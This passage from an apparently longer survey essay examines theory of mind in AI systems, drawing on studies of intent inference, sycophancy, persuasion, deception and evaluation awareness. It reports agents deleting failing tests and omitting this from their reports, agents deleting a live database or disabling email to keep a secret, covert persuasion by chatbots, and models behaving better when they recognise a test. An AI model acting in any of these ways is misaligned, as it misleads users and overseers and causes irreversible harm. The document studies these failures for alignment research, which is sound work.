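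The conclusion also covers only ability. A con artist has to know what people want and believe too, so being able to infer these things doesn't give a system a motive to help.

### Words as evidence

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and what the person wants, θ. Both start with the same probabilities for the possible values of θ, but only the person knows the real one. The robot therefore does best by working out what the person wants and helping her get it. If she wants coffee, the robot should aim to get coffee for her, not for itself. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

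The robot estimates θ as in Bayesian theory of mind, treating whatever the person says or does as evidence of what she wants.

The person has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what she wants. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50 to her, 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

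*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) describes a robot that expects people to act informatively, much as a hearer expects a speaker to choose words for a reason. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, this pragmatic robot and its partner cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a robot that interpreted its partner's actions as if she were cooking alone. When the partner chose much more randomly, the figures fell to 29% and 24%. The simulated partners behaved as the pragmatic robot assumed they would, so the experiment shows how much such a robot could gain but doesn't test how well it would work with real cooks.

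A robot that doesn't expect people to communicate can also be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block has to go at the side for the shape she wants, but it can go at the side or on top for the other shape. If the robot initially assigns probability b to her shape and she puts a block at the side, the probability rises to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.25, it rises only to 0.4, so the robot carries on with the wrong shape, and nothing else she could do would stop it. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, which would have removed all doubt, so it takes the block at the side as a signal that she wants the first shape.

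Critics of pragmatic robots point out that the person a robot is observing may not have been signalling anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so leaves them more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

Assistance games make the role of inference precise, but they assume the robot's motive to help. They define the robot's reward as the person's reward, whereas developers of real agents have to instill a similar motive through training.

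### "Make the tests pass"

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Make the tests pass." Tests are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. She might want working code, or she might only want a report with a green tick beside every test, by any means. From what it knows about people who write software, the agent gives these goals probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Someone with either goal would be equally likely to use these words. If that likelihood is 0.3, then:

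P(working code | words) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.95

Any other likelihood would give the same result, because it cancels out. Her words rule out many other things she might want, but they can't distinguish between these two, so the agent gets the right interpretation entirely from what it already knew about people. For the two goals to be equally probable, someone who only wanted the green report would have to be 19 times as likely to say what she said. That might be true of a request like "I don't care how, it just has to be green for the demo."

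If the agent can fix the code, it hardly needs this calculation, since working code also produces a green report. The calculation matters when the agent can't find the bug and could get a green report only by deleting the failing tests. She probably doesn't want that, so the agent should tell her it couldn't fix the code.

An agent that deletes the tests anyway may have misread her, or it may have read her correctly and not complied. Developers need to know which, because better inference would fix only the misreading. If a program rewarded the agent during training whenever the tests passed, the agent may have learned to delete tests regardless of what it can infer about users. Several checks would help to tell the two apart:

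| Check | If the agent misread her | If it read her correctly but didn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a fresh copy of the agent what she wants | It answers that any green report will do | It answers that she wants working code |
| Tell the agent that she wants working code and the tests must stay | It stops deleting them | It may go on deleting them |
| Make the bug easier to fix | It still deletes tests, if that is quicker | It may fix the bug instead |
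| Read its final report to her | It mentions the deletion openly | It may leave the deletion out |

No single check is enough, because an agent could describe the user's goal correctly when asked but fail to use it while working. The models that correctly inferred that Mary couldn't see the mould often failed in the same way. If the agent describes the goal correctly and stops deleting tests once told to, it probably had the ability and didn't apply it, but if it keeps deleting them, it isn't complying. Researchers can also probe open models for the user's goal, as Kwon did for recognition and critique.

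### Taking the user too literally

In an example from Liu and colleagues, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that payments that time out have usually gone through, so an agent that does only what she asked will charge customers twice. She wants to charge them once, but she has a false belief about what a time-out means. Real users, like this owner, can know what they want but be wrong about the facts. The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined excludes such mistakes because both players always see the true state of the world.

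Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks around such gaps. Each task has five requirements, and the user's first instruction covers at most two. An agent could discover all five by reading the project's records or running experiments. A language model plays the user and, after a failed attempt, complains about something a user would notice, such as a double charge. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

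| Model | Full instruction, one attempt | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 11% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 22% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 25% | 61% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81% | 28% | 63% |

The eight strongest models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on the first attempt when they had only the partial instruction. These scores understate how much the models got right, because missing one requirement counts as failure. GPT-5.6 Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements, compared with 89% with the full instruction. Telling models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted, rather than as the complete request, raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points.

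Much of this is a failure to investigate rather than a failure to infer what the user thinks. In 21 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent's own test showed the problem, but the agent changed nothing. In another 10, which most resemble failures on a false-belief task, the agent built the user's mistaken belief into the software even though the records contradicted it.

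The Instruction Inference task in *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) depends more directly on inferring a goal. In one of its 20 scenes, a simulated person walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. The gem she seems to be after is also behind a yellow door, so a helpful agent brings both keys. Fifty-two students, given two worked examples, identified the person's goal 80% of the time. With the same examples, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%. With seven worked examples and some extra rules, including one to apply theory of mind, they scored 85% and 80%. Each scene counts for five percentage points, so with the longer prompt these models did about as well as the students did with two examples.

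### Asking about vague instructions

Agents can also ask questions, but older ones rarely did so on their own. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 software bug reports until they lacked important details. Without encouragement, the models tested almost never asked about those details. When told that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 82% of the shortened reports and only 3% of the complete ones, while Qwen 3 Coder still never asked. Making the models ask helped all of them, raising the number of bugs fixed by up to 74%.

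The models also asked different questions. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there. It asked about four questions per bug, while Qwen asked six to get about the same amount of information. DeepSeek's model often asked about technical details that a user might not know, so choosing a useful question also requires some idea of what the other person knows.

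*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, with software that passed every test on 67% of the jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between its results without the missing information and its results with all of it. The agents were prompted to ask, so these results don't show whether they would have asked on their own.

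Li and colleagues also used something like the first check for the deleted tests, quizzing a separate copy of each agent on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the software met 86% to 91% of the requirements that the copy explained correctly, but only 34% to 68% of those it got wrong. So misunderstanding the client accounts for some of the failures. But for 6% to 8% of all requirements, the copy explained the requirement correctly and the software still didn't meet it. The agents had no obvious reason not to comply, so they probably lacked the skill. This is a third possible explanation when an agent does the wrong thing.

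The scores developers publish show little about how well models infer intent. *SLR-Eval* (2026) lists 26 public coding benchmarks that six developers reported with their models between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, each task specifies in advance what the software should do.

### Guessing too freely

An agent that fills in gaps in an instruction can guess wrong and act on the guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and worded each in 32 ways. The agents could act without asking for confirmation. When the instruction named the exact target, agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase like "the old one", which could refer to several things, they did so in only 9% of such runs and changed the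 wrong thing in 75%.

The agents were no more careful when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the job affected only a contained system and in 64% when it affected a shared or live one. How often they asked depended mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 in under 2%. Four of the five combinations of agent and model used small models, so the strongest models may do better.

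In the block-building game with Pia and Lisa, guessing was worthwhile once the guess had a 75% chance of being right, but the threshold should be much higher when a wrong guess can't be undone. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test version of a system at a company called PocketOS, deleted the company's live database and backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

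Liu and colleagues want agents to look beyond their instructions, while Ji and colleagues want them to stay within what the user intended. Agents can do both if their developers separate inferring what a user wants from having permission to act on it. The agent working on the checkout should read the logs and simulate time-outs, since it can do so without harming anyone. But it should get the user's consent before deleting a branch, even if it is probably right about which one she meant.

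People's wishes also have limits that they seldom mention. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and control of a computer, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, often trying to make them fail. One agent was supposed to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program. It had correctly recognized that someone wanted secrecy, but not that hardly anyone would want it if it meant losing the use of email. It also hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone.

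### A crisis behind an ordinary question

A chatbot shouldn't always act on the most probable interpretation of a message. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots a message from someone who had just lost their job and wanted to know about tall bridges. Some only listed bridges.

Most people who ask a chatbot about bridges are curious about bridges. Suppose that one in 1,000 is thinking of suicide, and that such a person is 20 times as likely to also mention losing a job. If the message mentions a lost job, the odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. A chatbot that acts on the most likely interpretation will still list the bridges. But asking how the person is doing does little harm if the worry is misplaced, and could matter a great deal if it isn't. Even with perfect inference, the chatbot would also need to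 weigh the harm each mistake could do.

Several studies have found that chatbots have trouble with distress that people don't state outright. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports that every model it tested had difficulty with indirect messages and requests for information. One, grok-4-fast, often added a brief caution and then gave the information anyway. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), models' replies improved matters in 68% of the simulated scenarios about depression but only 35% of those about psychosis. The paper suggests this may be because the depressed characters named their symptoms while the others only described what they were doing. The conditions differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

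In a clearer case of missed intent from that study, a person mentions automating bill payments, writing down passwords and leaving documents in a folder for a niece. The models praised this as practical and responsible, which it would be if the person were going on a long trip. A chatbot can recognise the danger only by inferring why someone would do all of these things now.

Some chatbots seem to notice that a user is in danger and still respond badly. In a test from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model played an elderly widow who was planning suicide. A companion chatbot with a "Friend" persona called her preparations "loving" and "beautiful", and in 20 turns it never directed her to help. It expressed some general concern, so it may have inferred part of what she meant. If so, better inference alone would not have been enough, because the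 persona's warmth made its replies more harmful.

The right response is also not always clear. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 prompts that express distress indirectly, partly from sources in Singapore. In their view, a test has to reflect culture, setting and disagreement among practitioners. For example, a worrying remark calls for a different response in a search box than in a chat with a counsellor.

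### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. A sycophantic chatbot may understand its user very well, unlike the one that lists bridges. Moore and colleagues found that models encouraged users' delusions, and think sycophancy is the likely cause. The clinical guidelines they reviewed tell therapists not to go along with delusions and to challenge a client's thinking where appropriate. Challenging someone's beliefs requires much the same understanding of them as flattering the person does.

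Preference tuning can reward flattery. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A model trained on such comparisons can earn a higher rating by working out what the user believes and agreeing with it, so better inference of users' beliefs would make sycophancy worse.

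Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. If it answers correctly without the opinion but wrongly after the user suggests a wrong answer, lack of knowledge didn't cause the error. Agreeing with a stated opinion doesn't require much theory of mind, though, because the model can just repeat it. Flattery is stronger evidence that the model has inferred an opinion when the user hasn't stated one. Kwon contrasts sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user believes, with unwanted feedback, such as critiquing a proud builder's birdhouse, which gives too little weight to what the user wants.

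A model is sometimes right to agree with a user. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the norms of good conversation depend on what the conversation is for. Someone writing a story may want a character who believes the earth is flat, and a model that kept correcting the character would be a poor collaborator. In a scientific discussion, the same claim needs evidence, even if the user wants the model to agree. So a conversational agent has to recognise what kind of conversation it is in, and some of its norms don't come from the user's wishes.

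### Whose intent counts

Even knowing exactly what a user wants at this moment may not determine what an agent should do. Someone who asks at two in the morning for help with a furious resignation letter wants to send it now, but may be glad the next day if the agent suggested waiting. Refusing to write the letter would put the agent's view of her interests above her decision, whereas writing it and mentioning that she could sleep on it leaves the decision to her. When a landlord wants help hiding mould from a tenant, his intention is clear, but helping him would harm someone who isn't in the conversation.

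An agent may also have several users who want different things. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended assistance games to this case and pointed out that people may then have a reason to mislead the agent. Suppose an agent orders one lunch for Ruth and Ben, choosing the food with the highest total value to them. Ruth values Thai food at 6 and pizza at 5, while Ben values them at 4 and 8. The totals are 10 and 13, so the agent should order pizza. But if Ruth claims that she values Thai food at 10 and pizza at 0, the totals become 14 and 8, and the agent orders Thai.

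An agent that treats words as evidence should therefore consider why each person is saying them. Fickinger and colleagues studied a version in which people first make choices for themselves while the agent watches. To exaggerate, Ruth would then have to turn down pizza she would have enjoyed, so she has less reason to mislead the agent.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had to decide whose wishes to follow, because each had an owner but could also receive messages from other people. Some agents followed these people's instructions or gave them sensitive information, and some were vulnerable to impersonation. An agent can understand a stranger's request perfectly and still fail its owner by carrying it out. It also needs to know whether the stranger has the authority to make the request, which it can't work out from the stranger's intentions.

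Economists call the difficulty of getting one party to act on another's behalf the principal–agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses this framework to argue that researchers should ask when misalignment tends to arise, rather than which values are correct. This advice is useful for designing an agent that works for one owner and corresponds with many other people, but an agent working for a landlord, for example, still needs some standard that doesn't come from the landlord.

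### The cost to privacy

An agent needs information about its user to infer what she means. In the example with the drafts, the agent has to read the user's email log to discover that she is mistaken about what she sent Maria. A chatbot can connect a question about bridges with a lost job only if it remembers the job loss, which the person may have mentioned weeks earlier.

Models can also infer things that people never chose to reveal. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models guess attributes such as location, income and sex from what people had written on Reddit. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. An agent may therefore be able to infer a pregnancy or an illness that a person has kept out of the conversation.

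An agent can leak whatever it stores about its user. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps a profile of the user in a file and gives it to the model on every turn, along with other notes. The profile helps an agent interpret vague requests from its owner, but it is also available when a stranger writes. Developers could have agents infer only what the current task requires, keep different people's conversations apart, and let users read and correct what an agent has recorded about them. Each of these limits makes some mistakes more likely. A chatbot that forgets everything at the end of a conversation can't later reveal that someone lost their job, but it also can't take that into account when the same person returns and asks about bridges.

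## Persuasion, deception and reading the evaluator

The agent that checked the email log can correct its user because it knows she is wrong about which draft she sent Maria. It would need the same inference to mislead her. Suppose it has accidentally deleted the final version and is trying to hide this. It could write, "The draft you sent Maria is safe," which is true, but she would wrongly conclude that the final version is safe.

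Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, describes a similar problem with explanations. An assistant that works out what someone already knows can leave out what they don't need to hear, but it can also leave out what would change their mind, and they would struggle to tell which it had done.

### What a deceiver has to infer

Deceiving someone means intentionally getting them to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A model that gives the wrong date because it is mistaken about the date isn't deceiving anyone. How much a deceiver has to infer about the hearer depends on the method of deception.

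| Method | What the deceiver has to infer |
|---|---|
| Telling a lie | That she doesn't know the truth and will believe what she hears |
| Saying something true but misleading | What she will conclude from it, given what she already believes |
| Fooling someone who expects a trick | What she thinks the deceiver intends |

None of these methods requires the deceiver to know why the target believes what she does. The deceiver needs to know what she wants only if the aim is to get her to do something. Someone who tells everyone the same lie can fool trusting people without considering what any of them thinks, so successful deception is weak evidence of a theory of mind.

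Researchers often define deception by behaviour because it is unclear whether language models have intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a model's output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and a trusting reader who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. A model could meet this definition without representing the reader at all.

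Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models with stories about a burglar who asks which of two rooms contains a valuable object, and gave the models the goal of protecting it. GPT-4 pointed out the wrong room 98% of the time. In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick, so the model should point out the right room. GPT-4 did this only 12% of the time, or 70% when it reasoned in writing first. Yet in similar stories, it correctly predicted 95% of the time where someone who had heard about the trick would look. This is another case where a model can make an inference when asked but often fails to act on it.

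*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that these prompts spelled out what each character knew and supplied the goal. The results therefore show that GPT-4 could choose a deceptive action, but not that it had a deceptive aim of its own. A simple rule such as "send burglars to the wrong room" would also explain why it did well with a trusting burglar and badly with a suspicious one.

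### Finding out what someone knows and wants

Real persuaders usually have to find out what the other person thinks. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built this into a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, such as plans for regulating AI. Each proposal has three effects, which the target may like, dislike or not care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader can reveal or withhold effects but can't lie about them.

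Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target adds a point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each it dislikes. A game might look like this:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and increases public trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

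The persuader has to reveal two effects and keep quiet about two others. Revealing effects at random works at most 7.5% of the time.

The target was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and liked, and in the other it had to ask. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see this information, but did no better than chance when it had to ask. It tended to reveal effects straight away, averaging 2.3 in its first message compared with 0.5 for people.

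Hinting to o1-preview that it might want to ask questions didn't help much. But when the game made it choose between asking and revealing on each turn, it won 80% of its 20 games. Evidently it could use the answers but seldom asked questions without being made to choose. Models without built-in reasoning also asked more in this format but didn't win more often, so they seem to have been unable to use what they learned.

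*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* repeated the game with OpenAI's newer o3 and then replaced the program with people. Some played a role with assigned preferences, and others used their own.

| Target | People, had to ask | o3, had to ask | People, had the information | o3, had the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
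| Person with their own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When o3 had to ask, it averaged fewer than one question per game with human targets, yet it persuaded them at least as often as human persuaders did. Its messages to the role-players would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games, as would the human persuaders' messages. Both must have succeeded mostly by other means, such as rhetoric or the other player's goodwill. The role-players were right to go along with some of these arguments, since their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been.

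The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games that used people's own preferences, mainly because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. When they relaxed these exclusions, o3 no longer did significantly better with the information than without it.

People found the original game hard too, and some never won. The target also volunteers nothing, which is unusual in conversation, and o3 may have relied on the cooperation people normally offer. But the game shows that a model can be good at working out what to say to someone while being bad at getting the information it needs to do so.

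### Arranging what people see

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can change beliefs without talking. The model moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms until each character believes what the task specifies. To give Sally her false belief, for example, it could send her out before moving the chocolate. The researchers also asked the models questions about finished stories that matched the tasks. The results below are for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

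| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The two Claude models and Gemini were much better at saying what characters believed than at bringing those beliefs about. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and was the only model to outperform people. It completed 74 tasks after getting a question about the matching story wrong, so acting on beliefs isn't always harder than describing them. But GPT-5's success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did.

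The models were better at inducing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for alignment, but it is weak evidence because people showed the same pattern. Inducing a false belief is harder because it also requires keeping evidence from someone, so the gap reflects difficulty rather than reluctance. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. However, the characters always went where the model sent them without wondering why, whereas a real person might become suspicious.

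### Debaters, canvassers and a covert chatbot

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters they recruited, including four world champions, chose the policies to argue about and prepared for around eight hours each. In text conversations, the debaters increased people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

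The AI systems' advantage in arguing about policy seems to come largely from how much information they give, which doesn't require much knowledge of the listener. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against AI. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

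Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as an everyday assistant. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which isn't distinguishable from zero, although there was a small effect on a finer scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support in another group by 21 points.

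The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Even after the researchers added prompts to encourage talk about economics, 40% of its users never saw basic income mentioned. On the finer scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would be about 0.06 for them, still far below the open effect. But these mentions were brief. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to praise it, views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations. Covert persuasion could therefore matter more on subjects that people often bring to a chatbot.

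The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only 14% of the AI systems' effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05, though the covert effect would presumably fade too.

### Good arguments or the right person

Studies that compare personalised with generic persuasion test more directly whether knowing the listener helps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with language models. Some models had information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes their age and politics. Having this information increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average,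 and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

Personalising can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader who isn't sure what someone is like may do better with a good general argument. Other results are mixed. For example, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent.

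Still, a "generic" chatbot can respond to what people tell it. In the study with 77,000 people, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. That could be because it answered people's objections, or because a conversation contains more information. Someone's age and politics are also poor substitutes for knowing what they believe about the issue.

MindGames suggests that a model of the individual matters most when persuasion depends on what the listener doesn't find out. Although someone with a good case can often just present it, the persuader in MindGames couldn't win by telling the target everything, because the full facts favoured another proposal. It therefore needed to know what the target already knew.

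### Working out what a test is for

When a teacher asks what seven times eight is, a pupil assumes the teacher knows the answer and infers that the question is a test. Inferring why someone is asking is ordinary pragmatics, and a language model can do the same with an evaluator. If a prompt describes Sally, a basket and a box, the model can infer that it is probably a false-belief test, because few people write about them for any other reason.

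Recognising a test can inflate a model's scores on familiar stories. It can also make tests of behaviour less reliable, if the model behaves better when it infers that someone is checking. A sycophantic chatbot similarly adapts its answers to please its users.

Human participants can also guess what researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people were unlikely to have only pretended to change their minds, because the effect was still detectable months later. Researchers can't easily rule out similar pretence in models. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognise an evaluation, citing Joe Needham and colleagues' 2025 paper *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. Slater's team saw no sign that this had affected their own results, but note that no established tools exist for investigating it.

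A test provides less evidence the more often a model both recognises it and changes its behaviour. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an agent is unreliable, meaning that it would misbehave in 30% of situations like those in their tests, while a reliable agent never would. If the agent passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is unreliable should fall to about 0.3%. But if an unreliable agent would recognise 80% of the tests and behave well in those, the probability falls only to about 5.6%. If it would recognise all of them and behave well, the probability stays at 10%.

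Recognising a test isn't misconduct in itself, and a model may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But its developers can't show this with more tests that the model recognises.

### Whether to limit the ability

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists invasion of privacy among the risks of a better theory of mind. Street adds that a model could use theory of mind to steer people towards a product or a candidate, and cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to judge them. The ability to read an evaluator may be the strongest reason to limit theory of mind in models, because it makes the other misuses harder to detect.

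But safe assistance also depends on theory of mind. Without it, an agent can delete the wrong draft, or a chatbot can list bridges for someone in a crisis. Agents may also need it to protect themselves and their users. *A ToM inspired agenda for AI safety research*, a tentative post on LessWrong, suggests that theory of mind may favour defenders, because recognising a scam should be easier than keeping one up. Nobody has shown this, and a scammer can try many targets and needs to fool only one.

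Limiting a model's theory of mind would do little to prevent mass persuasion, since the AI systems that beat the debaters relied mainly on the number of claims they made. It would do more against a deceiver who has to decide what to hide from a particular person. But removing only the harmful uses would be hard, because they rely on the same inferences as the helpful ones, and the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found weren't specific to reasoning about minds.

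Developers have a better case for limiting what agents do with theory of mind than for limiting the ability itself. They can forbid hidden instructions to argue for a cause, and they can check the accuracy of what a persuasive system tells people, since its listeners mostly can't. They can also make some deceptions harder. For example, keeping a deletion log that the agent can't edit would protect the user's final draft better than making the agent unable to tell which draft she thinks she sent.
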